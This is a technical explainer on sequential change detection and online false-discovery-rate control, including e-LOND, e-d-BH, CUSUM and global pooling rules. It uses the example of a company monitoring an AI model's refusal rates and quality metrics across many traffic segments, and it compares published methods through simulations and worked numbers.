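In one simulation, each value depended on the one before it, and 40% of the tests involved a real change. Over 500 tests, e-LORD detected 70.0% of the real changes, e-SAFFRON 70.5% and e-LOND 30.9%. Over 1,000 tests, e-LORD and e-SAFFRON still detected about 70%, while e-LOND detected 23.9%.

The advantage depends heavily on the starting value of *ω*. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting it to one divided by the total number of tests. When they used one divided by the square root of that number instead, e-LORD's detection rate over 1,000 tests dropped from 70.1% to 16.2%.

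A permanent monitor has no fixed total number of tests. If the company planned for one year, or 365,000 tests, its first significance level would be 0.05/365,000, the same as under a Bonferroni correction for all streams and days. With the recommended settings, a year without discoveries would leave about 14% of the budget, and five such years would leave about 0.005%. Zhang and colleagues propose a decaying-memory version for long runs, but given the same discoveries, its budget shrinks just as fast as the original's and its multiplier is never larger.

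They also tested the methods on the taxi data, which give the number of passengers in each half hour over seven months. The data include five known disruptions, such as the New York marathon and a snowstorm. The next table shows how many half-hour periods each method flagged and what share of them fell outside the marked disruptions. The last two rows show results for versions of the new methods that use p-values.

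| Method | Target FDR | Periods flagged | Share outside marked disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-LORD | 10% | 47 | 8.5% |
| e-SAFFRON | 10% | 46 | 8.7% |
| e-LOND | 10% | 33 | 6.1% |
| LORD++ | 20% | 257 | 26.1% |
| SAFFRON | 20% | 595 | 36.1% |
| e-LORD with p-values | 20% | 201 | 19.7% |
| e-SAFFRON with p-values | 20% | 259 | 19.5% |

LORD++ and SAFFRON exceeded their target, as expected if the p-values were dependent. But this is only one dataset, and Xu and colleagues caution that its labels are incomplete, so some detections counted as false may be real. The simulation is better evidence that e-LORD beats e-LOND, but only for streams where changes are far more common than the company would expect.

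### FDR at a fixed time

The LOND guarantee applies at any test number chosen in advance. For example, after 30,000 tests, the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries so far is at most 5%. This is an average over many hypothetical runs of the same monitor, so the share in the company's actual list of discoveries can be much higher. If no stream has changed, the guarantee means only that the list has at least a 95% chance of being empty.

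Controlling the FDR at 5% doesn't mean that any particular alert has a 95% chance of being real, or that 95% of this week's alerts are real. It also doesn't limit the number of missed changes, since a monitor that never raises an alarm misses every change and still has an FDR of zero.

An engineer may open the list because it has suddenly grown, rather than at a time chosen in advance. Xu and colleagues describe a stricter measure, SupFDR, which is the expected value of the highest proportion of false alarms the list ever reaches. Keeping SupFDR below 5% also keeps the FDR below 5% at any stopping time. The proof for e-LOND limits each false alarm's share of the list at every later moment, so e-LOND controls SupFDR.

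### Bounds for any set of alerts

Even SupFDR is an average, and Fischer and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* that the false share can vary so much that controlling its average may not be enough. Their approach, online closed testing, gives a minimum number of real changes in any set of tests an engineer selects. With 95% probability, these minimums are simultaneously correct for every set and at every time, so the engineer can choose the set after seeing the results.

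Fischer and Ramdas's algorithm, SeqE-Guard, works by multiplying e-values. To find the minimum for all tests so far, it does the following after each test:

1. Multiply the new e-value by all the earlier ones still in use.
2. If the product is at least 20, raise the minimum number of real changes by one and remove the largest e-value from further use.

Suppose the first five e-values are 5, 4, 0.8, 0.5 and 14. After the second test, the product is 20, so at least one of the two streams has changed, and the algorithm removes the 5. After the fifth test, the product of the remaining four is 22.4, so at least two of the five streams have changed. None of the five e-values reaches 20, the threshold for a single test at the 5% level, so testing each stream separately would have detected no change, even without a correction for multiple testing.

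The algorithm doesn't identify which two streams changed, but the engineer can narrow the search by considering only the first, second and fifth streams, for which the minimum is still two.

SeqE-Guard requires each unchanged stream's e-value to have an expected value of at most one given the earlier e-values, so overlapping windows cause the same problem as with e-LORD. Fischer and Ramdas also provide a version for arbitrarily dependent e-values.

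## Combining change detection with multiple-testing control

CUSUM adds up evidence over time but limits false alarms on only one stream. Online testing methods such as LOND limit errors across all reported changes, but they usually test each window of data separately.

| | CUSUM on each stream | Online testing with LOND |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | A long average wait for a false alarm on one stream (ARL) | A low expected share of false discoveries in the whole list (FDR) |
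| Unit of decision | A stream, which may have changed at any time so far | One stream in one window |
| Memory of past evidence | Adds up the evidence since the last restart | Keeps none from earlier windows; past discoveries affect only the level |
| Threshold over time | Constant | Gets stricter while there are no discoveries, looser after each one |
| Restart | From zero whenever the sum falls below zero, and usually after an alarm | Every window starts from zero |

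### What memory is worth

The billing stream, with 1,000 questions a day and a normal refusal rate of 2%, shows how much memory matters. If the rate rises to 3%, an average day has 30 refusals instead of 20, which is about 2.3 standard deviations above normal. In the LOND example, the level after the first 1,000 tests was about 5 in 100 million, so a single day would have to be about 5.3 standard deviations above normal to raise an alarm, which takes 44 refusals. Even at the new rate, such a day would come only once every few months, and the level would keep falling in the meantime.

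CUSUM can be at least as strict as the daily test and still detect the change quickly. With a likelihood-ratio threshold of one billion, the estimated delay is 20.7/0.0022, or about 9,400 responses, which take nine to ten days to arrive. This is only about 50% longer than the delay of about 6,200 responses with a threshold of one million. If the chart's actual ARL is again about 600 times the guaranteed one, it is about 600 million days, compared with 20 million for the daily test, so the chart would also raise fewer false alarms.

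Online testing can close much of this gap if the company uses it on accumulated evidence. At the same level of 5 in 100 million, e-LOND requires an e-value of 20 million, which can combine evidence from several days. A bet that starts on the day of the change reaches that value in about 7.6 days. But the company doesn't know when a change will start, so it has to keep opening new bets. Each new bet is another hypothesis, which further lowers the levels for later ones.

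Some streams may have only a p-value. Xu and Ramdas show how to convert p-values into e-values, so that these streams can be put in the same list as those that already have e-values.

*An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2024) recovers some of the lost power by letting later discoveries lower the limit for earlier tests. Suppose test 1,000 has an e-value of 5 million and there are no discoveries yet, so it misses the limit of 20 million. If three other tests later succeed, the limit for a list of four is 5 million, and test 1,000 joins the list. The method never withdraws a discovery, makes every discovery that e-LOND makes, and controls the FDR at any stopping time, however the tests depend on one another. The weights on new tests still shrink, though, so a late change remains hard to detect.

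### Why a finite ARL rules out FDR control

The obvious alternative is to keep CUSUM's constant threshold and ask for a limit on the FDR as well. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove, in the October 2026 version of their paper, that no method can offer both if people choose when to read the list. Their proof considers the global null, the situation in which no stream has changed:

1. If the ARL is finite, the first alarm is certain to come eventually.
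2. Suppose an engineer reads the list at that moment. It has at least one entry, and every entry is false.
3. The false share is therefore 100% in every run of the monitor, so its average, the FDR, is 100% too.

The family-wise error rate is also 100%. Raising the ARL from 1,000 days to 10,000 delays this list but doesn't improve it. The FDR can still be limited at each fixed date, because the list is empty on most dates and an empty list's false share counts as zero.

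Halme and Koivunen explain that controlling the FDR regardless of when changes occur also caps the PFA, as in online testing, which makes the ARL infinite. Researchers have built methods with this control by running CUSUM with thresholds that rise over time, so a change that comes late may take a long time to detect.

Another option is to limit false alarms over a shorter period. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) limits the probability of at least one false alarm within a moving window and sets the thresholds by simulation. It argues against the standard corrections on the grounds that repeated tests for a change are highly dependent.

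### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead let the permitted error grow with the time spent monitoring. Their measure, error over patience (EOP), is the largest possible value of

error rate at the time of reporting / expected time monitored

The maximum covers every possible set of change times and every stopping time with a finite average. The error rate can be the FDR, the FWER or the expected number of false reports.

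If a method keeps the EOP for the FDR at or below *α*, and someone reads the list after at most *B* days on average, the list's FDR is at most *αB*. A company that wants an FDR of at most 10% over 90 days can set *α* to 0.1/90, or about 0.0011 per day. Its engineers can then read the list at the first alarm, at the fifth, or whenever they see something worrying on the dashboard, as long as they read it within 90 days.

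The same limit guarantees an ARL of at least 1/*α*, here 900 days, for the whole system. It also gives guarantees when some streams have changed. Suppose the company responds only once five streams are on the list, and at most two streams ever change. At least three of the five reports are then false, so the average wait for such a list is at least three-fifths of 900 days, or 540 days.

After 900 days of monitoring, the limit allows an FDR of 100%, which makes it useless. Like the FDR itself, it applies only to an average, not to the share of false alarms in any one list.

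Ramdas generalizes e-detectors to "clocks" that can count patience in collected samples instead of days, which would suit a company that samples some streams irregularly.

### e-d-BH and e-d-Bonferroni

Dandapanthula and Ramdas give two methods that control the EOP. Both run an e-detector, such as a Shiryaev–Roberts (SR) or CUSUM statistic, on each of *K* streams. The first, e-d-BH, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the detector values at every check. It finds the largest *r* for which the *r*-th largest value is at least *K*/(*αr*), then reports the *r* streams with the largest values. The threshold is therefore *K*/*α* for the largest value and half that for the second largest.

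The second method, e-d-Bonferroni, reports every stream whose value reaches *K*/*α*. This is the same as running separate charts with one high threshold.

The proof for e-d-BH is short:

1. If the method reports *r* streams, each of them has a detector value *M* of at least *K*/(*αr*). Rearranging this shows that 1/*r* is at most *αM*/*K*.
2. Each false report makes up 1/*r* of the list. The false share is therefore at most *α*/*K* times the sum of *M* over all unchanged streams.
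3. On average, an unchanged stream's *M* is at most the expected time monitored. There are at most *K* such streams, so the FDR is at most *α* times the expected time monitored.

For e-d-Bonferroni, *αM*/*K* is at least one for every false report, so the same sum limits the expected number of false reports. This is stricter than limiting the FWER, because the FWER can never exceed that number.

Neither proof assumes that the streams are independent, but the third step requires each detector to remain valid for someone who can see all the streams. Suppose a phrase-matching rule scores refusals immediately, while human reviewers grade the same responses a day later. The first stream partly reveals what the second will show the next day. An engineer who watches both could time a report so that the average detector value at that moment is higher than the theory allows. Metrics that arrive together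 don't cause this problem, however closely related they are, as long as each one's bet is fair given everything seen before.

*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) shows that the same issue arises with e-processes and is easy to overlook because each stream's evidence looks valid by itself.

### A quarter of monitoring with 1,000 streams

With 1,000 streams, 90 daily checks and an error budget of 10%, *K*/*α* is 1,000 × 90/0.1 = 900,000, so the e-d-BH threshold is 900,000/*r*.

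Suppose the three largest detector values one morning are 950,000, 500,000 and 280,000, and the rest are close to zero. The thresholds are 900,000, 450,000 and 300,000, so e-d-BH reports the first two streams. e-d-Bonferroni would report only the first.

In the billing example, suppose the company updates the detector once a day. If only the billing stream changes, the estimated delay in detecting a rise from 2% to 3% is the logarithm of 900,000 divided by 2.2 nats per day, or 6.2 days. If ten streams change in the same way, the threshold for reporting all of them is 90,000 and the delay is 5.2 days. With 50, the threshold is 18,000 and the delay is 4.4 days. Under e-d-Bonferroni, the delay stays at 6.2 days however many streams change. Separate charts with a threshold of 1,000 would take only 3.1 days, but they could produce about one false alarm a day across the system. It seems worth waiting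 three extra days to avoid that.

Real changes in some streams also make it easier for e-d-BH to report a false change in another. When no stream has changed, the guaranteed average wait for a false report is 900 days. If up to ten streams change, the guarantee drops to 900/11, or about 82 days. The guarantee for e-d-Bonferroni stays at 900 days, so e-d-Bonferroni is the better choice for alarms that trigger an automatic rollback.

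At the end of the 90 days, the company can reset every detector and begin a new period with a new budget. If nothing ever changes, it should expect a false alarm in at most one in ten periods. However, a reset also erases the evidence of any change that has just begun.

### What the first alarm contains

Before EOP, *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (Gandy and Lau, 2012) combined CUSUM with Benjamini–Hochberg in a different way. At every check, the method computes a p-value for each stream, which is the probability that an unchanged stream's chart would be at least as high at that time. It then applies Benjamini–Hochberg to all the streams' p-values. For independent streams, this controls the FDR at each fixed time.

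Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested the effect of reading the list at the first alarm instead. They simulated 100 independent streams of normally distributed data for 400 observations, with an error budget of 5%, and repeated each setting 3,000 times. When no stream changed, the first-report FDR was 0.027 for e-d-BH and 0.906 for the Gandy–Lau rule.

The Gandy–Lau rule's FDR was 0.051, 0.054 and 0.047 at observations 100, 200 and 400, close to the 5% target and consistent with its guarantee. But the rule corrects only for the number of streams, so looking 400 times brings back McPherson's problem, in which repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm.

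Dividing the rule's 5% level by 400 makes the rule safe but slower. Its first-report FDR fell to 0.004. When 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation at observation 101, its first report after the change took about 38 observations on average, compared with 29 for e-d-BH. The first report contained an average of 2.1 real changes with e-d-BH, 1.8 with the adjusted rule, and 1.1 with e-d-Bonferroni. An engineer who stopped at the first report would therefore miss nearly all of the 50 changes with any of these methods.

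### Time to find most of the changes

A second experiment measured how long each method took to have at least 80% of the changed streams on its list at the same time. It included separate SR charts, which corrected for the 400 observations but not for the 100 streams.

It also included SHEREF, from *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025). SHEREF divides each SR value by the time monitored so far, which turns it into an e-value, and then applies the e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg. If each stream produces one value per day, the delays in the table are in days.

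| Method | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changed | Days to identify 80% of 10 changes | Days to identify 80% of 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3.1% | 103.8 | 112.0 |
| Separate SR charts | 97.0% | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| SHEREF | 5.9% | 77.1 | 68.3 |

The separate charts were the fastest overall, but they raised a false alarm in 97% of the runs without changes. With 50 changes, e-d-BH took nine days longer than the separate charts, and e-d-Bonferroni took 44 days longer.

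A simple calculation explains most of the difference between the two EOP methods. A shift of half a standard deviation gives 0.125 nats of evidence per observation. With e-d-Bonferroni, every stream has to reach 800,000, which should take about 109 observations. To report 40 of the 50 changed streams, e-d-BH needs each of those 40 to reach only 800,000/40 = 20,000, which should take about 79 observations.

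Dandapanthula and Ramdas also prove that, for independent streams with normally distributed data, no method with the same EOP limit can have a much shorter worst-case delay when the limit is very strict. Strong evidence that other streams have changed can't replace evidence from the stream itself. Detecting that something somewhere has changed is easier because a method can pool evidence across streams. Under such strict limits, e-d-BH and e-d-Bonferroni are equally good, but the table shows how much they can differ at realistic settings.

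These simulations made detection easier because every method was given the exact baseline and the size of the shift. Dandapanthula and Ramdas relaxed some of these conditions in a test with many extreme values and correlated streams. The detectors used only the sign of each observation, multiplying the evidence by 1.5 for a positive value and by 0.5 for a negative one. e-d-BH still identified changes sooner than e-d-Bonferroni. This is encouraging for messy production data, although the method still relied on the assumption that values under normal conditions were symmetric around zero.

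### Fixed dates or any time

Like the Gandy–Lau rule's guarantee, SHEREF's applies at each fixed time, but it also allows dependence between streams and over time. This may be enough for a company that reviews its list every Monday regardless of what the dashboard shows. The guarantee no longer applies if engineers choose to look because an alarm has gone off. In the simulation, when no stream had changed, SHEREF's FDR was 0.0015 at observation 400 but 0.059 at the first report, slightly above the 5% target.

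SHEREF's threshold also rises in proportion to the time monitored. For the company's 1,000 streams and a 10% limit, it is 10,000/*r* on day 1, 900,000/*r* on day 90 and 3.65 million/*r* after a year. So it starts below the e-d-BH threshold, equals it on day 90 and exceeds it after that.

A company that wants the FDR limit to hold at every stopping time, however late, can replace the e-detectors with e-processes that use the shrinking stakes described earlier. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that this also limits the PFA of the whole system to 10%. As with a single stream, late changes then take longer to detect.

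The next table gives the estimated delays when only the billing stream changes, from 2% to 3%. The e-d-BH row applies if the company starts over every 90 days and the change doesn't begin just before a reset.

| Method | When the 10% FDR limit applies | Change after 30 days | Change after 1,000 days | Change after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | Any report within a 90-day period | 6.2 days | 6.2 days | 6.2 days |
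| SHEREF | Any date chosen in advance | 5.8 days | 7.3 days | 7.9 days |
| e-processes | Any report at any time | 7.3 days | 10.4 days | 11.6 days |

Even the strictest guarantee adds only about five days to the detection delay after ten years. That may be acceptable for a change of this size, but the differences would be several times larger for a rise from 2% to 2.5%.

### Reports that disappear

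All three methods in the table use the current evidence, so a stream can stop being reported even if nobody has fixed the problem. Suppose there are two streams with e-processes and a 5% limit. The method reports one stream if its e-value is at least 40, and both if each is at least 20. On Monday the values are 30 and 25, so it reports both. On Tuesday they are 30 and 15, so it reports neither. The first stream is no longer reported, even though its own evidence hasn't changed, because the second stream's evidence weakened.

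An engineer would probably want Monday's reports to stay on the list. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, show that keeping them can break the FDR guarantee. They replace each e-process with its highest value so far, so no report disappears. In an example they built from two dependent e-processes, the FDR rose to about 1.08 times the intended limit. In a more ordinary simulation with 200 correlated streams, it stayed below the limit.

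Their fix is an "adjuster", a function that reduces the highest value so far by enough to make it a valid e-process again. One adjuster takes the square root and subtracts one. With a threshold of 10,000, the original e-process has to reach about 100 million, which adds about four days to the delay in the billing stream. Another adjuster needs only about 2.1 million, which adds 2.4 days. Because the violation in the counterexample was so small, a company might reasonably keep old reports on display and accept that the limit is approximate, but it shouldn't do the same for alarms that trigger a rollback.

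### Bayesian rules

Bayesian methods combine a prior, which is a probability distribution for when each stream will change, with the data to calculate the probability that each stream is still unchanged. The rule in *Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures* (2022) can be set to report as many streams as possible while keeping the average of these probabilities across the reported streams at or below 5%. If the four lowest probabilities are 1%, 4%, 9% and 15%, it reports the first three streams, whose average is 4.7%. Adding the fourth would raise the average to 7.3%.

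The Bayesian rule works very well when its prior is right. Dandapanthula and Ramdas ran simulations in which each stream had a 50% chance of never changing, and the others changed after 100 observations on average. The Bayesian rule made its first report 26 observations after the first change, with an FDR of 0.038. e-d-BH took 53 observations and made no false reports in 3,000 runs. A company with good records of past incidents therefore has reason to use them to estimate a prior.

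When the prior was wrong and no stream changed (the global null), the same rule had a first-report FDR of 0.949. The guarantee averages over the prior, which gives the global null a probability of only 1 in 2^100 with 100 streams, so even an FDR of 1 in that case would have almost no effect on the average. This case matters most for a production system, where a month with no changes may be normal.

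MD-FDR, an earlier Bayesian rule, requires stronger evidence for each stream and was much less sensitive to the prior. When no streams changed, its FDR was 0.029, about the same as that of e-d-BH. When 50 streams changed at observation 101, MD-FDR took 27 observations to report a change and e-d-BH took 29. When they changed at observation 251, e-d-BH still took 29, but MD-FDR took 33 because the prior made such a late change seem less likely.

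*Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures* acknowledges that the prior and the distribution after a change can be hard to specify. It also assumes that streams change independently, which would often be wrong for the company because one faulty model update can change dozens of its streams on the same day.

### Streams that recover or leave

The guarantees for e-d-BH assume that each stream changes at most once and that the monitor keeps watching every stream after reporting it. In practice, a stream may change repeatedly, as when a bug fix returns the refusal rate to normal and a later update raises it again. Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that covering repeated changes, or the permanent removal of reported streams, would require accounting for errors that accumulate over successive decisions.

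Gandy and Lau designed their charts for streams that recover. They had hospitals in mind, which can't close for a reset whenever their results look bad. Their chart keeps running after an alarm, and an upper limit stops it from climbing so high that it takes too long to come down once the stream recovers. In their example, a stream was abnormal from time 20 to time 60, and the chart signaled from 33 to 66. Without the upper limit, it signaled until 86. A chart that restarted after each alarm gave four separate signals and didn't show when the problem had ended.

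However, their FDR guarantee counts a report as false only if the stream has been normal since its chart was last at zero. An alarm that lingers after a bug fix therefore doesn't count against the limit, even though it may send an engineer looking for a problem that no longer exists.

SHEREF allows the company to remove streams and add new ones, as long as it caps the number of active streams and doesn't use future data to choose them. Lee and colleagues tested this with 100 active streams over 30 time steps, replacing each reported stream with a new one. With a target FDR of 10%, changed streams went unreported for a total of 466 stream-steps under SHEREF and 826 under an earlier method, D-FDR. SHEREF's actual FDR never rose above 1.3%, so it was much more conservative than necessary. A boosted version that assumes independence over time cut the total to 238, with an FDR of up to 8.1%. The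 shifts were three standard deviations and most streams changed within the 30 steps, so the test provides little evidence about small, rare changes.

Permanent removal can also call for a different error measure. Chen and Li (2019), in *Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams*, consider exam questions that may leak to future test takers. The examiners withdraw a question once they believe it has leaked, and they need to limit the share of leaked questions among those still in use. Chen and Li's Bayesian rule keeps the expected share below a chosen limit. For some standard models with a known prior, they prove that no other rule with the same limit keeps more questions in use at any time. The company would face a similar problem if it sent every reported segment to human staff and wanted to know how many of the segments still handled by the assistant had gone wrong.

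## Monitoring segments and related metrics together

The methods so far start from a given list of streams, but a company first has to decide how finely to split its traffic, and both fine and coarse splits can hide a change.

Suppose the assistant has 10,000 scored responses a day, and 100 of them (1%) are to Portuguese questions. If the refusal rate in that segment rises from 2% to 3%, a CUSUM chart with a threshold of one million needs about 6,200 responses, or 62 days, to detect the change. Lowering the threshold to about 1,600 would only shorten the delay to about 30 days. The overall refusal rate would rise only from 2.00% to 2.01%, and a chart designed to detect that rise would need about 54 million responses, or almost 15 years.

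If refusals rise from 2% to 3% in every segment, the overall chart takes only 15 hours to receive the 6,200 responses needed to detect the rise, while the Portuguese chart still takes 62 days.

Many real changes fall between these two cases. Suppose the traffic consists of 100 segments of this size, and ten of them change. The overall rate rises to 2.1%, which takes about 55 days to detect, only slightly less than 62 days. If an engineer knew in advance which ten segments would change, they could combine those segments' 1,000 daily responses and detect the rise in about six days. Nobody knows this in advance, but it helps to test whether anything has changed before trying to find which segments changed.

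### Has anything changed?

The simplest global rule runs a CUSUM chart on each stream and raises an alarm when the highest value of *W* reaches a threshold. It uses only one stream's evidence, so it gains little when many streams change slightly. Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, proposed adding up the charts instead:

*W* of stream 1 + *W* of stream 2 + … + *W* of stream *K* ≥ threshold

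Mei proved that, in the limit of very rare false alarms, this rule minimizes the delay for every possible combination of changed streams. At realistic settings it is slow when only a few streams change, because it also adds up the noise from all the others. With 100 unchanged streams and charts designed for a shift of one standard deviation, the sum is about 53 on average. The threshold for an ARL of 5,000 is 88.5, so a single changed stream has to supply most of the difference. The highest-value rule raises an alarm when that stream reaches only about 13.

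Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, reduce the noise by assuming that only a fraction *p*₀ of the streams has changed. For each possible starting time, their rule computes

sum over all streams of log(1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀ × exp(*U*²/2))

and raises an alarm when the largest of these sums reaches a threshold. *U* is the stream's average since the assumed start, measured in standard errors above the baseline and set to zero if it is below. With *p*₀ = 0.1, a stream whose *U*²/2 is 1 adds only 0.16 to the sum, while one at 10 adds 7.7. The rule estimates the size of each shift from the data, so the operator doesn't have to guess it. But it assumes that all the changes start together, and it has to store recent observations.

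Chan (2015), in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, applies a similar filter to ordinary CUSUM values:

sum over all streams of log(1 + *p*₀ × (0.64 × exp(*W*/2) − 1))

The constant 0.64 applies to charts designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation. With *p*₀ = 0.1, a *W* of 1 adds about 0.006, while a *W* of 10 adds 2.3. The charts keep their simple recursion, and each stream can change at its own time.

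The table shows average delays from simulations of 100 independent streams with an ARL of about 5,000. The changed streams shift by one standard deviation.

| Global rule | 1 stream changes | 5 change | 10 change | 50 change | All 100 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single value | 25.5 | 15.5 | 12.6 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Mei's sum | 53.2 | 15.7 | 9.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Xie–Siegmund mixture | 31.6 | 10.4 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
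| Chan's transformed CUSUM | 26.4 | 10.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Filtering matters more as the number of streams grows. When one of 10,000 streams changed, Mei's sum took 247 observations to detect the change and Chan's method took 40. Chan also simulated a staggered change, with the first stream shifting at observation 1, the second at observation 2, and so on, much as when a company rolls out an update one region at a time. Mei's sum took 11.9 observations and the transformed version took 10.9, so the filter didn't slow detection there either.

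An operator who has no idea how many streams will change can run two mixtures at once. Xie and Siegmund tried this with *p*₀ at 0.02 and 0.33 on 400 streams. When two streams shifted by one standard deviation, the pair needed an average of 22.9 observations to detect the change, while a single mixture with *p*₀ = 0.1 needed 27.1. They also found that setting *p*₀ somewhat too high hurts detection less than setting it too low.

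### The price of naming the streams

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared these global rules with e-d-BH, which has to identify the changed streams. They simulated 50 independent streams, set every method's threshold for an ARL of about 1,000, and changed 5 or 25 streams at observation 101. The delays in the table are averages over runs with no alarm before the change.

| Method | Shift of 0.4, 5 changes | Shift of 0.4, 25 changes | Shift of 0.75, 5 changes | Shift of 0.75, 25 changes |
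|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 43.6 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 10.2 |
| Mei's sum | 37.2 | 8.0 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| Xie–Siegmund mixture | 33.9 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| Chan's transformed CUSUM | 43.7 | 8.8 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

The global rules detected the change about three times as fast as e-d-BH when half of the streams changed, but the best global rule cut the delay by less than a third when only a tenth changed. I expect an even smaller saving for a problem confined to one or two segments, since there is little evidence to pool.

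Chan's method did badly in the first column because its charts were designed for a shift of one standard deviation, not because of pooling. After a shift of only 0.4, each chart still drifted downward. Mei's sum had the advantage of using the true shift.

The methods also differed in how often they raised early false alarms, even though their ARLs were equal. In the runs with 25 changes of 0.4, the mixture and Chan's method each raised an alarm before the change about 9% of the time, compared with 3.3% for Mei's sum and 2.6% for e-d-BH. The 9% isn't unusual, since a detector with a constant false alarm rate and an ARL of 1,000 would raise an early alarm in about 10% of runs. Mei's sum and e-d-BH probably had fewer early alarms because they start at zero and take a while to reach their normal levels.

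### From a global alarm to a segment

After a global alarm, an engineer has to find what changed. The natural order is to look at the whole system first, then the 25 segments, and then the 40 metrics within any segment that seems to have changed.

Each step needs its own error control, because a correct global alarm does not limit false reports about individual segments. Suppose one of 25 segments has changed and the global alarm sounds. If the engineer then tests each segment at the 5% level, the tests on the other 24 will produce 1.2 false reports on average, with a 71% chance of at least one if the tests are independent.

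The top-level test also has to combine the evidence from the segments rather than pool their responses into one overall rate. If the engineer looked at segments only after the overall refusal rate triggered an alarm, the Portuguese problem could go undetected for 15 years.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas give a suitable test for the top level. It adds up the e-detector values of all *K* streams and raises an alarm when the total reaches *K*/*α*. With the company's 1,000 streams and its error budget of 10% over 90 days, that is 900,000. The same threshold can serve at every level: the engineer reports a segment if the values of its 40 streams add up to 900,000, and a single stream if its own value does. The proof takes three steps:

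1. If the engineer reports a segment or stream in which nothing has changed, the values of all the unchanged streams must add up to at least 900,000.
2. On average, each unchanged stream's value is at most the expected number of days monitored, so over 90 days the average total is at most 1,000 × 90 = 90,000.
3. A nonnegative quantity with an average of at most 90,000 has at most a 10% chance of reaching 900,000.

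The chance of any false report, at any level, is therefore at most 10%, provided each detector remains valid for someone who sees all the streams. The proof doesn't depend on how the engineer groups the streams, so after an alarm they can also search by region or customer, or pick a group because it looks suspicious.

Suppose three metrics in the Portuguese segment have values of 500,000, 300,000 and 150,000, and everything else is near zero. e-d-BH reports nothing, because its thresholds for one, two and three streams are 900,000, 450,000 and 300,000. But the three values add up to 950,000, which is above 900,000, so the engineer can report that something in the segment has changed without yet knowing which metric.

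Making e-d-BH wait for this global alarm wouldn't delay its reports. When it reports *r* streams, each has a value of at least 900,000/*r*, so the total has already reached 900,000.

This test is still much slower than Mei's for broad changes because it adds likelihood ratios, while Mei's adds their logarithms. If 100 streams each have a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the ratios add up to 100,000, which has a logarithm of about 11.5, but the logarithms add up to 691. A company could run both tests and divide its false-alarm budget between them. It would then sometimes know that something had changed well before it knew where. In the simulation with 25 small changes, Mei's alarm came about 19 observations before e-d-BH's first report.

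### Pooled and stratified comparisons

In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) calculates the added burden of requiring an answer for every segment. The paper compares two systems, such as an assistant before and after an update, on the same questions. It uses confidence sequences, which are interval estimates that stay valid however often someone checks them.

A pooled design draws questions in the same proportions as the target traffic and keeps one interval for the average difference between the systems. A stratified design keeps a separate interval for each segment and combines them. In a simple case with *J* equal segments, the combined interval is at least √*J* times as wide as the pooled one, so the comparison needs roughly *J* times as many questions. With 25 segments, the interval is at least five times as wide, and the comparison needs about 25 times as many questions.

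Hait also simulated four unequal segments. The best stratified design took a median of 4,520 questions to determine which system was better, while the pooled design took 965. Drawing more questions from the segments with the most variable results, and reweighting them, reduced that to 765. The simulation somewhat overstates how many extra questions stratifying requires because, as Hait notes, sharper methods exist for testing a single average across segments.

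The pooled design gives no guarantee about any one segment. An update could improve the average and still make the Portuguese answers worse. If the company needs to decide quickly whether to release an update, it can base the decision on the pooled result and keep the segment charts running afterwards.

### When the traffic mix changes

An overall rate can also change because the mix of traffic has shifted, as in the earlier example, when a flu outbreak brought more Spanish questions about drug doses.

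A change in the mix can also hide a real problem. Suppose an update raises refusals from 22% to 30% on dosing questions and from 2% to 2.5% on the rest. In the same week the outbreak ends, and the share of dosing questions falls from 10% to 5%. The overall rate falls from 4% to about 3.9% (0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2.5%), even though the assistant now refuses a larger share of both kinds of question.

Holding the segment mix fixed corrects this. Hait's pooled estimate weights each result by its segment's share of the target mix divided by its share of the sample. With the original mix as the target, each dosing question gets a weight of 0.10/0.05 = 2 and each other question gets 0.90/0.95 = 0.95. The reweighted rate is 5.25%, so the rise is visible. In the flu example, the reweighted rate would have stayed at 4%.

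Reweighting makes the estimate noisier when a few responses have large weights. It also requires knowing each segment's probability of selection, which the company can ensure by deciding how many responses to score from each segment. It can't correct for a change in the mix *within* a segment, such as a rise in the share of questions about one dangerous drug.

### One cause, many alarms

The company computes 40 metrics from the same conversations, so a single bug can set off many alarms. If the assistant starts to refuse ordinary questions in Spanish, its refusal rate rises, its helpfulness scores fall, its answers get shorter and more users complain. An engineer may get four alerts and investigate each one before finding the common cause.

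Correlation also causes problems for the global rules. In *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016) develop filtered sums like Chan's, including one that adds only the *r* largest charts. They assume that the streams are independent. The sum of 40 independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of 6.3. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 28.6, and a threshold chosen for independent streams would be far too low.

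Liu and colleagues suggest modeling how the streams normally move together and monitoring the residuals, which are what remains after subtracting the model's predictions. This works well for, say, a weekend dip that affects every metric. But a faulty update can also move all the streams together, and a model that treats such movement as normal will subtract the change the company wants to find. The company should therefore also monitor the shared movement as a separate stream.

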